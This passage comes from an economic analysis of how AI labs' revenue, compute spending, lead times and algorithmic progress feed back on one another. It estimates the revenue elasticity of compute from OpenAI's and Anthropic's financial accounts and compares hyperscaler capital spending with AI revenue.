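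The term y(m + d) covers revenue that pays for training compute and data, with no algorithmic progress. If this term alone is above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration. Leaving data aside, ym is the percentage rise in revenue from 1% more training compute, which is close to what β measures in the illustration. The runaway case with β above 1 is therefore a special case of this loop.

The last term covers revenue that pays for research compute. A lab spends its earnings on experiments and on running AI researchers, which produce better algorithms, and systems built with those algorithms earn more. In every term that involves money, investment rises in proportion to output, as it does under a constant spending ratio.

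The condition for acceleration comes from Davidson and colleagues, who model research sectors as a network in which progress in one sector helps research in others. Cunningham and colleagues apply their method to five quantities that build up over time: algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, experimental compute and compute for running AI researchers. They put the feedback in a matrix, where each entry gives the percentage by which one quantity builds up faster when another is 1% larger. Growth accelerates when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is roughly the strength of the whole network's feedback when all the quantities rise together in the right proportions. Several feedback loops can therefore accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone.

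Davidson and colleagues find that these loops must overcome diminishing returns to research. Automating research helps by strengthening the links between sectors. They also find that growth can still be explosive when there are tasks AI can't yet do, if automation of those tasks advances quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their data analysis, so they don't have to estimate five more elasticities (y, m, d, x and k), some of which have almost no data behind them. If y refers to GDP, the evidence so far suggests a very small value. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If y refers to a lab's revenue, the effect is much larger, but investors fund most of the labs' spending based on their expectations. They suggest that y could instead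 measure how much extra budget a more capable system attracts from any source. That definition would fit the labs' accounts better, but it would no longer describe a reinvestment rule.

For the algorithmic loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. That puts the loop at about 0.6, below the 1 it would need to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure is twofold, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research group METR, the loop is at about 0.3.

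The illustration's β gives a rough idea of what revenue would add. The training-compute channel contributes β. The paper estimates that a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, since both have roughly tripled each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and salaries for the rest, the research-compute channel therefore contributes two-thirds of β. The totals below come from the illustration, not the paper.

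| β | AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | AI makes researchers 2 times as productive | AI adds nothing to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Three of the six totals are above 1, although neither revenue nor AI research reaches 1 on its own. Leaving out the economic loops could therefore change whether AI progress appears to be accelerating. But the totals are probably too high, because engineers' productivity on their own tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole, and the estimate of β includes revenue growth from wider adoption.

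A total above 1 also doesn't give a date, because the condition doesn't include how long each loop takes. Nor does the total stay above 1, since the revenue channels weaken as sales approach the ceiling. With β at 0.5 and researchers twice as productive, it falls from 1.1 to about 0.7 by the time revenue reaches half the ceiling.

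## How delays between spending and earning add up

In the illustration, a dollar of revenue becomes working compute one year later, and the better AI it pays for starts earning immediately. In practice, a dollar goes through several delays before it comes back as revenue. These last from weeks to years, and not every dollar goes through all of them.

### From one dollar of revenue to the next

Building the data center usually takes longest. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Delivery can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They describe a New Jersey project whose developer planned to finish a first 50-megawatt building in four months. It took 10 or 11 months, which they still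 consider very fast for the industry.

Power equipment can take longer to arrive than the data center takes to build. Large transformers average 128 weeks from order to delivery, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) gives six-year lead times for gas turbines. Developers can avoid part of this wait by ordering equipment before they have a customer for it, but only if they can pay before the site earns anything.

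It is less clear whether sites are falling further behind schedule. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that such estimates count speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. Their own forecast for sites that the largest North American cloud companies build for themselves changed by only about 1% over six months.

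The lag between spending and earning is much shorter for chips and servers. Amazon says it pays for land, power, buildings and hardware between 6 and 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the lag is 6 months for hardware and 24 months for everything else, the average lag per dollar is about 12 months. The illustration's one-year lag therefore suits a company that already has buildings under way. A company that has to earn the money before it can start building faces the full two-year lag, because its chips need somewhere to run.

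Training adds the next delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A lab spends $1 billion training a model in one year, and the next year the model earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. This delay applies only to compute used for development. Compute that serves customers, which is half of a lab's total in another of Amodei's simplified examples, can start earning as soon as it is running.

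Customers then have to adopt the model. Amodei told Patel that individual developers and startups take up Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, many months before large enterprises do. A big company has to get approval from its lawyers, check security, justify the cost and roll the tool out to perhaps 3,000 developers. Tunguz, an investor who summarized Amazon's July 2026 earnings call, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects ordinary business software to become the largest source of AI demand but doesn't know whether that demand will grow as steeply as demand from AI labs.

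A lab collects its money quickly because customers pay as they use the model or soon after, but the company that owns the hardware has to wait longer. According to Tunguz, Amazon's servers take a little under three years to earn back their cost. Even after the servers start running, Amazon can't spend most of the money it put into them again for a year or more.

A dollar spent on servers for existing customers might return in about a year, while one that pays for a new site, then a new model, then a slow sale to a large enterprise might take four. A model with a single lag has to use an average of these delays.

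### Slower growth or a later curve

The effect of a longer lag depends on how strongly revenue responds to spending. Suppose first that revenue is proportional to spending, efficiency is constant, and each cycle of spending and earning triples both. If a cycle takes τ years, revenue grows by a factor of 3^(1/τ) each year.

| Lag | Annual growth | Time for revenue to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
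| 2 years | 1.73-fold | 8.4 years |
| 3 years | 1.44-fold | 12.6 years |

Every row requires the same number of spending and earning cycles, so doubling the lag doubles the time. In a model like this, the lag matters as much as the return on each dollar.

The result is very different if β is below 1 and efficiency keeps improving. Far below the revenue ceiling, revenue then grows at the rate g = βa/(1 − β), where a is the growth rate of efficiency. This rate does not depend on the lag, so a longer lag makes everything happen later without changing the growth rate.

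To find the delay, suppose the lag grows by one year and effective compute reaches every level D years later than before. Each budget now comes from revenue that is a year older, and revenue itself is running D years late, so the logarithm of the budget falls by g(1 + D). Efficiency on any given date hasn't changed, so the logarithm of effective compute falls by the same amount.

Effective compute grows at the rate g/β, since revenue grows β times as fast as effective compute. A curve that grows at that rate and runs D years late is smaller by (g/β)D. Setting the two amounts equal gives

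D = β(1 + D), so D = β/(1 − β)

When β is 0.5, each additional year of lag between spending and earning delays effective compute by one year. The delay is about five months when β is 0.3 and 2.3 years when β is 0.7. It grows without limit as β approaches 1, because at 1 a longer lag lowers the growth rate itself, as in the table.

If the added year comes from slow adoption, revenue is delayed both because the labs have less compute and because customers take another year to pay for what that compute can do. With β at 0.5, effective compute falls one year behind and revenue falls two years behind.

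This formula compares two economies with the same technology, one of which has always had a longer lag and so would have less revenue today. A forecaster's model, however, has to match the revenue AI companies actually have. If a forecaster assumes a longer lag, fitting the model to today's revenue means assuming that customers pay more for each unit of effective compute. Far below the ceiling, and with growth already steady, the fitted model then forecasts the same revenue on every future date as the model with the shorter lag.

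The reference run falls between these two comparisons. Both versions of it have the same technology and the same starting revenue and spending. Lengthening the lag from one year to two delays reaching half the ceiling from year 4.8 to year 5.4, and reaching 90% of it from year 6.9 to year 7.3. The delay is shorter than the full year given by the formula because the longer lag affects only budgets after the start. It is shorter still near the ceiling, where efficiency gains matter more than budgets.

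OpenAI's history suggested a β of about 0.5, so for the industry as a whole, a longer lag probably postpones growth more than it slows it. But the formula assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on revenue. If delayed revenue also delays better algorithms, the combined feedback is stronger than β alone and could exceed 1, as it does in some of the totals calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' condition. In that case, long lags would slow growth as well as postpone it.

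### Lead times that grow with scale

Both calculations assume a fixed lag. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argues that lead times get longer as labs build more, by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Lead time here means the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, and the estimate comes from the main obstacle at each scale of investment:

| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
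|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The evidence for the lower rows comes mostly from individual projects and typical delivery times. Meta waited about six months for an expansion of 10,000 chips. New chipmaking machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing them and reaching full production brings the total to about two years. TSMC's factory in Arizona is expected to take around three years to build, not counting permits.

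Longer lead times slow growth in this analysis because investors want to see results before they commit more. Epoch AI expects them to increase compute about tenfold at a time, deploying products and measuring returns before the next increase. The wait between increases gets longer with each step.

At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI projects the same cluster for about 2035, an average growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so adding the extra lead time once would delay the cluster by under two years. Most of the projected five-year delay therefore comes from the waits accumulating.

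A lag that grows with spending differs from a long but fixed lag because it puts the budget further behind revenue each year. Suppose the lag grows by a year each time spending rises tenfold, with β still at 0.5. Steady growth in spending then drops from 4.2-fold a year to about 2.1-fold. At that pace, the lag lengthens by nearly four months every year, so the budget moves only about eight months along the revenue curve in twelve months. Epoch AI considers it possible that the lag grows much less, perhaps by four months per tenfold rise in spending, in which case spending would grow about 2.9-fold a year.

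The projected slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI expected to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, well above the 2.2-fold trend. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Construction seems to take time even when money is available. The 2025 analysis cited a plan for 1.2 gigawatts at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, by 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that half of that capacity was running in April.

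The weaker part of the argument is probably the assumption that investors wait for results from one step before funding the next. Amazon expects to earn money on much of its 2026 investment only in 2027 and 2028, but customers have already committed to a substantial portion of that capacity. When labs sign contracts years ahead, the next step doesn't have to wait for those results, but labs have to guess how much they will be earning when the compute arrives.

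### Amodei's trillion-dollar mistake

Amodei explained this problem to Patel with round numbers. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so Anthropic had to decide early in 2026 how much compute it wanted for late 2027.

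A company that trusted the trend could commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total of $5 trillion. Amodei said that if revenue then turned out to be even $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

More ordinary forecasting errors would leave a much larger gap:

| What happens | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Annual compute bill | Shortfall |
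|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays tenfold | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | None |
| Growth is fivefold | $250 billion | $1 trillion | $750 billion |
| Revenue arrives a year late | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $900 billion |

The danger comes from combining fast growth with a fixed bill. If revenue is expected to grow tenfold a year but arrives a year late, the company has a tenth of what it expected. With 1.4-fold growth, the same delay would leave it with about 70%, which it might survive by cutting other costs. A long lead time also compounds errors about the growth rate. If revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it is half the forecast after one year and a quarter after two.

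The example is extreme because the buyer commits every dollar of forecast revenue to compute. Amodei described high profit margins as a buffer against buying too much compute. He said Anthropic had ordered enough compute to benefit from strong growth, but not from another full tenfold increase every year, so it risked being unable to serve all its customers.

Amodei was mostly uncertain about how soon customers would pay for advanced AI. He guessed that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners, was one or two years away. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that. He could imagine a five-year gap but doubted it would be that long, and he expected the industry to reach trillions in revenue before 2030.

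Under a strict reinvestment rule with β at 0.5, lengthening the adoption lag from one year to five delays effective compute by four years in the same-technology comparison.

Patel objected that a lab with a "country of geniuses" wouldn't need to wait for slow customers, because it could have its AI do AI research or start companies. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, so spending $1 trillion a year on compute might not gain much over spending $300 billion, while the larger bill could destroy the company. Patel's objection is strong on capability, since a lab can use its own AI for research the day it finishes training, but that research brings in no money to pay for compute until someone buys the result.

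### Overbuilding and then cutting

Companies that order compute based on forecasts can keep building long after demand has slowed. Suppose revenue has been tripling every year, and companies order enough compute to serve the revenue they would have if that continued. Just after they place an order, growth falls to 1.5-fold a year. The longer the lead time, the more they will have overbuilt.

| Lead time | Capacity compared with what customers need | Time until demand catches up |
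|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 4 times | 3.4 years |
| 3 years | 8 times | 5.1 years |

Until demand catches up, the companies have no commercial reason to buy more compute, so orders could collapse even while revenue grows 50% a year. The pause would be shorter if chips wore out quickly and longer if better software let the same chips serve more customers.

A strict reinvestment rule avoids this. With s at 1, a lab spends what it earned one lag earlier, which is less than it earns now as long as revenue is rising. With β below 1, the effect of a one-off budget error also shrinks with each later budget instead of causing repeated booms and cuts.

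But a modeler can bring the problem back by choosing s from a period of rapid growth. If revenue is tripling every year and spending equals current revenue, spending is nine times the revenue of two years earlier. Setting s to 9 with a two-year lag reproduces that history. Once revenue has grown only 1.5-fold a year for two years, the same rule sets spending at four times current revenue, and someone outside the industry has to supply the difference. When that outside funding stops, spending falls by three-quarters, to the level of current revenue.

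*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of supply, demand and investment that produces boom and bust. Supply grows with investment, and investment rises when supply meets demand, because success attracts money. Supply and investment both decay gradually. Demand recovers over time but falls as supply satisfies it.

The outcome depends on a parameter that sets both how strongly investment responds when supply meets demand and how quickly supply uses up demand. When the parameter is below 0.001, investment dies away. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles at a steady level. Above that, the market goes through repeated booms and busts without any outside shock. When the model links several technologies so that demand for one enlarges the market for others, the cycles can become chaotic and demand eventually collapses.

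The cycles in Roman and Bertolotti's model resemble overbuilding from long lead times, but the model has no fixed delay between spending and supply. Investment and supply build up and fade gradually, so investment made during a boom keeps adding to supply after demand has dropped. Demand in the model works like hunger, which a meal removes for a while, whereas a company that automates one task with AI may want to automate more. Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameter values to illustrate typical behavior and did not fit them to AI companies. The model shows that a strong enough response by investors can cause cycles, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an AI downturn is or when one would happen.

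The order in which companies pay for a data center gives them some protection. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a site opens. Epoch AI estimates that hardware is about two-thirds of the total cost, so a company that sees demand weaken before buying servers can leave the building empty and save most of the money. Contracts with chip suppliers and tenants may make that harder. Bryant also notes that some experts welcome construction delays because they keep capacity from outgrowing demand.

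A glut of compute has mixed effects on the date of full automation. Amodei pointed out to Patel that a lab that overestimates demand loses money but has more compute left for research. Overbuilding could therefore speed up AI progress for a year or two before spending cuts slow it down.

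## Setting the numbers from AI companies' accounts

Until October 2026, modelers had to set the numbers in a reinvestment rule mostly from press reports and occasional company statements. Anthropic then published a prospectus for selling its shares on the stock market, and it added third-quarter results on November 2, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Modelers can use these accounts to measure one large lab's revenue and compute spending fairly precisely. The revenue elasticity, β, takes more guesswork, because the accounts don't show what the lab would have earned with less compute.

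### Annualized and yearly revenue

You and Bye put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.6-fold in 2025, and at the 2026 pace it would grow 7.5-fold in a full year. Growth may have slowed within 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again.

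Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, up from roughly $71 billion a month earlier (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August, so the combined figure was probably above $120 billion by November.

Anthropic calculates its annualized figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. The figure therefore treats one unusually busy month as if it lasted all year. Anthropic recorded $17.0 billion in revenue from July to September, or $67.8 billion a year at that pace.

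The gap is wider over a whole calendar year. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, which put its revenue for the year at $13.07 billion. Anthropic ended the year at $9 billion annualized, but its revenue for the year was about $4.5 billion. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor of G over a year, the year's total is a fraction (1 − 1/G)/ln G of the final annualized figure. That fraction is 61% when revenue triples and 39% when it grows tenfold. Assuming smooth growth between the figures in You and Bye's series gives about $46 billion of revenue for the twelve months to August 2026, less than half of the $105 billion.

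A reinvestment rule can use either annualized or yearly figures, as long as spending and revenue are measured the same way. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, 3.8 times its 2025 revenue. Dividing the same $50 billion by its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 gives at most 2.5, which makes OpenAI look much less dependent on outside money than it was.

### What a dollar of revenue pays for

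Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any revenue left over after costs in 2025. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and almost half of that went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's spending from press reports and compared it with the spending of two Chinese labs, Minimax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

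| | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Share spent on research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Share spent on compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Share spent on staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
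| Share spent on other costs | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic spent 60 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, which left a gross margin of 40%. It spent another 91 cents on research compute and 64 cents on staff and everything else. Of the Chinese labs, Z.ai spent more than ten times as much on staff and research compute as on serving customers, and Minimax spent five times as much, because both had so few sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

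Published margins can leave out some of the cost of serving users. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's internal "compute margin" as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. This excludes the cost of running ChatGPT for free users, so a modeler who treated the margin as the research budget would overestimate that budget.

Anthropic earned less than 70 cents per dollar of compute spending in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, Sacra reports. Anthropic blamed the drop on $5.0 billion of compute it had rented at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

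According to its third-quarter accounts, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure and about 33 cents on staff and other costs for each dollar of revenue. It also recorded a 12-cent non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. These add up to $1.03, so the company made an operating loss.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, on revenue of $33.2 billion. That was after paying $18.8 billion for compute. Adding this back gives a rough upper limit of $25.4 billion, or about 76 cents per dollar of revenue, on what Anthropic could have spent on compute without investors' money. Even this may be too high, because labs pay staff partly in shares, and employees who accept shares instead of cash are in effect helping to finance the company.

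The illustration's spending ratio, s, is 1. Lowering s to 0.76 would delay the path by only a little over two months once the effect of the starting point has faded. The choice of lag matters much more when a modeler measures s from the accounts. The table compares the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 with its revenue in earlier quarters.

| Revenue from | Quarterly revenue | Spending ratio |
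|---|---|---|
| The same quarter | $17.0 billion | 0.58 |
| One quarter earlier | $11.6 billion | 0.85 |
| Two quarters earlier | $4.7 billion | 2.1 |
| One year earlier | $1.4 billion | 7.1 |

With a one-year lag and s at 1, the rule would have predicted $1.4 billion of compute spending. The ratio of 7.1 comes mainly from how fast Anthropic's revenue grew during that year, so it would be far too high for a period of slower growth. The ratio doesn't mean investors paid for most of the compute, since revenue from the same quarter was more than enough to cover it.

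Some future revenue is also already committed. Rijo reports that Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, almost all for compute and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Tully found that 70% of the largest contracts, measured by value, can't be cancelled, so Anthropic has to pay for that compute even if customers buy less than it expected.

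### Estimating the revenue elasticity

The simplest estimate of β is the increase in log revenue divided by the increase in log effective compute over the same period. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose about tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose roughly 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million. The rougher estimate of 0.5 used electrical capacity, which rose only 9.5-fold.

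Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as the illustration assumes, they multiplied effective compute by another 9 over the two years. The total increase is then 17 × 9, or 153-fold, and

β = ln 10 / ln 153 ≈ 0.46

The uncertainty in OpenAI's chip count has little effect on β. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents, and β falls only from 0.49 to 0.44 across that range. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect. β would be 0.81 with no algorithmic progress and 0.31 with tenfold progress each year.

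The estimate also depends on the company and the period.

| Company and period | Revenue growth | Compute growth | β if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | β if algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 10× | 17× | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6× | 4.5× | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, January to August 2026, at a yearly pace | 7.5× | 4× | 0.81 | 0.55 |
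| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026 | 13× | 6× | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Some of the compute figures are rough. The 2025 row assumes that Anthropic's compute grew as fast as OpenAI's, which fits reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. The 2026 row for the two labs uses Epoch AI's growth forecast for that year. For Anthropic alone, compute spending rose 4.3-fold, and the table assumes that each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation. The 1.4 figure is probably too high, because the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

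The last two rows are poor guides to the long run. Anthropic took business from OpenAI, so its β is higher than the industry's. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, which would have brought in a burst of revenue that later improvements might not repeat.

Quarterly figures are even less stable. Anthropic's revenue rose 2.4-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while its compute spending rose 1.6-fold. With the illustration's efficiency gains, that implies a β of 1.05, which is in the runaway range. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose 1.5-fold and compute spending 1.8-fold, for a β of 0.41. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), the biggest open question about the company's finances is why revenue growth slowed. Demand for its products might be close to saturation, or the slowdown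 might be temporary.

Price cuts partly explain why Anthropic's revenue growth slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, even though total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80% in July. When competition forces labs to pass efficiency gains on to customers, a β measured from revenue gives the right budgets for a reinvestment rule but understates how quickly AI is taking over work.

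The value of β also depends on which kind of compute the modeler counts. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If revenue tripled that year and algorithms improved threefold, β would be 0.53 with raw computing power and 0.42 with agent capacity.

A β between 0.3 and 0.6 seems reasonable for the industry over several years. In the illustration, revenue passes half the ceiling at about year 3.8 if β is 0.6 and year 9.3 if β is 0.3.

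Uncertainty about algorithmic progress causes little of that spread if the modeler uses the same rate of progress to estimate β and to run the forecast. Faster progress lowers the estimate of β, and the two effects nearly cancel. Revenue reaches half the ceiling at year 5.3 with threefold progress and a β of 0.46, and at year 5.0 with tenfold progress and a β of 0.31. Most of the uncertainty about the date comes from whether compute caused the revenue growth.

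### Did more compute cause more revenue?

Friar presents compute as a cause of OpenAI's revenue growth. In the January post that reported compute and revenue tripling together, Friar writes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have brought faster adoption and more sales.

But demand also leads labs to buy compute. Friar wrote in January that OpenAI commits capital in stages, "against real demand signals", and that usage sometimes runs ahead of capacity. According to OpenAI's July post, the company decides on investments by looking at user growth, business commitments, revenue and how heavily customers use its systems.

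Suppose a company always spends half its revenue on compute, and word of mouth triples its sales. Its compute budget triples too. Revenue and compute would rise together, as they did at OpenAI, even if the extra compute brought in no new customers.

Friar's explanation has some support. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment. Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for short-term compute also suggests that it had customers waiting. During a shortage, a lab can sell the output of each new server almost at once, so revenue rises nearly in proportion to the compute that serves customers. A forecaster can infer little from this about the next tenfold increase in compute, because labs would eventually run out of waiting customers.

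The simple estimate of β also credits compute and algorithms with revenue growth that comes from wider adoption. A modeler can separate out adoption by writing

growth in log revenue = β × growth in log effective compute + d

where d is the growth that would have happened if compute and algorithms had stayed frozen. Nobody has measured d for OpenAI, but different guesses show how much it matters. The table applies them to OpenAI's tenfold revenue growth from 2023 to 2025, with algorithms improving threefold a year. The last column uses the illustration and assumes that adoption stops adding to growth from the start.

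| Revenue growth over the two years from adoption alone | β | Year when revenue reaches half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | 0.32 | 8.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.18 | 17 |

If adoption continued at the same pace instead, the three cases would give almost the same forecast, with revenue growing 3.2- to 3.4-fold a year while it is far below the ceiling. All three fit the same history, so their forecasts differ only when adoption slows. You and Bye expect this kind of growth to slow significantly after a few years, unless each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption.

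Some evidence suggests that adoption has been substantial. OpenAI found that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900%. You and Bye argue that if the two labs' combined revenue passed $300 billion and AI then stopped improving, AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry, which would mean more than a threefold rise from adoption alone.

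None of this gives a value for d, because the models were improving throughout. A large company might spend nine times as much on Claude because the new model can do more of its work, or because the company took a year to give the old model to all its programmers.

To estimate β properly, a researcher would need a change in compute that was unrelated to demand. For example, if a lab's data center opened six months late because an electrical transformer failed to arrive, the researcher could compare the lab's sales with those of a rival whose data center opened on time. Anthropic's deal to rent an entire data center from xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, would be unsuitable despite the large, sudden rise in compute, because Anthropic wanted the chips after demand had already surged. Even the comparison with a rival would overstate β for the industry as a whole, because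 some of the delayed lab's customers would buy from the rival.

### Labs' share of the world's compute

The same difference between one lab and the industry applies to compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. With xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still less than half. Much of the rest runs other companies' models or the systems that choose which ads and posts people see on Google's and Meta's sites.

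A modeler who combines lab revenue with industry compute will get the wrong β. In 2025, the two labs' combined revenue grew 4.6-fold while the world's AI compute grew about threefold. With threefold algorithmic progress, those figures give a β of 0.70, compared with 0.59 when the modeler uses the labs' own compute. The higher value is partly due to compute that the labs took over from other users.

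Using totals for the whole industry doesn't fully solve this. You and Bye cite an estimate that all generative AI was earning close to $200 billion a year by August 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic earned more than half of the revenue with a much smaller share of the chips. Some of the other chips also bring in money, but companies report it as advertising revenue. Dividing generative AI revenue by all AI compute would make the labs' chips look much less profitable than they are.

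The labs' share of the world's compute also limits how long they can keep growing at recent rates. In Epoch AI's example, two labs start with 20% of that compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up economic growth.

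With β at 0.46 and algorithms improving threefold a year, quadrupling compute over the year raises revenue about 3.1-fold. If the labs' compute could grow only 2.6-fold, the latest rate for the total computing power of all AI chips, revenue would also grow about 2.6-fold. A forecaster who fitted the model to the labs' recent growth would miss this slowdown even with the right β.

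## Checking whether AI spending waits for revenue

Anthropic's accounts can't show whether the whole industry follows a reinvestment rule, because labs rent much of their computing power from companies that buy the chips and put up the buildings. The labs pay those companies back over several years. To test the rule on the industry, a modeler has to compare AI revenue with capital spending, which is what companies pay for long-lasting assets such as servers and data centers.

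### Capital spending and AI revenue

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of this spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up their capital spending from company filings and forecasts. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, so the increase since then is a rough measure of the AI buildout. The table compares that increase with the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of each year.

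| Year | Capital spending of the five companies | Increase over 2022 | Revenue of the two labs | Increase per dollar of lab revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | $71 billion | $2.1 billion | $34 |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $226 billion | $6.5 billion | $35 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | $600 billion | $30 billion | $20 |

If the industry spent only what AI had earned, the last column would be close to $1. The figures overstate the imbalance because the two labs used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But even a fifth of the increase is $4 to $7 for every dollar the two labs were earning.

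A fixed multiple above 1 doesn't fit well either. The multiple that matches 2024 and 2025 predicts an increase of about $1 trillion for 2026, compared with $600 billion in the forecasts. Spending started far ahead of revenue, and revenue has been catching up.

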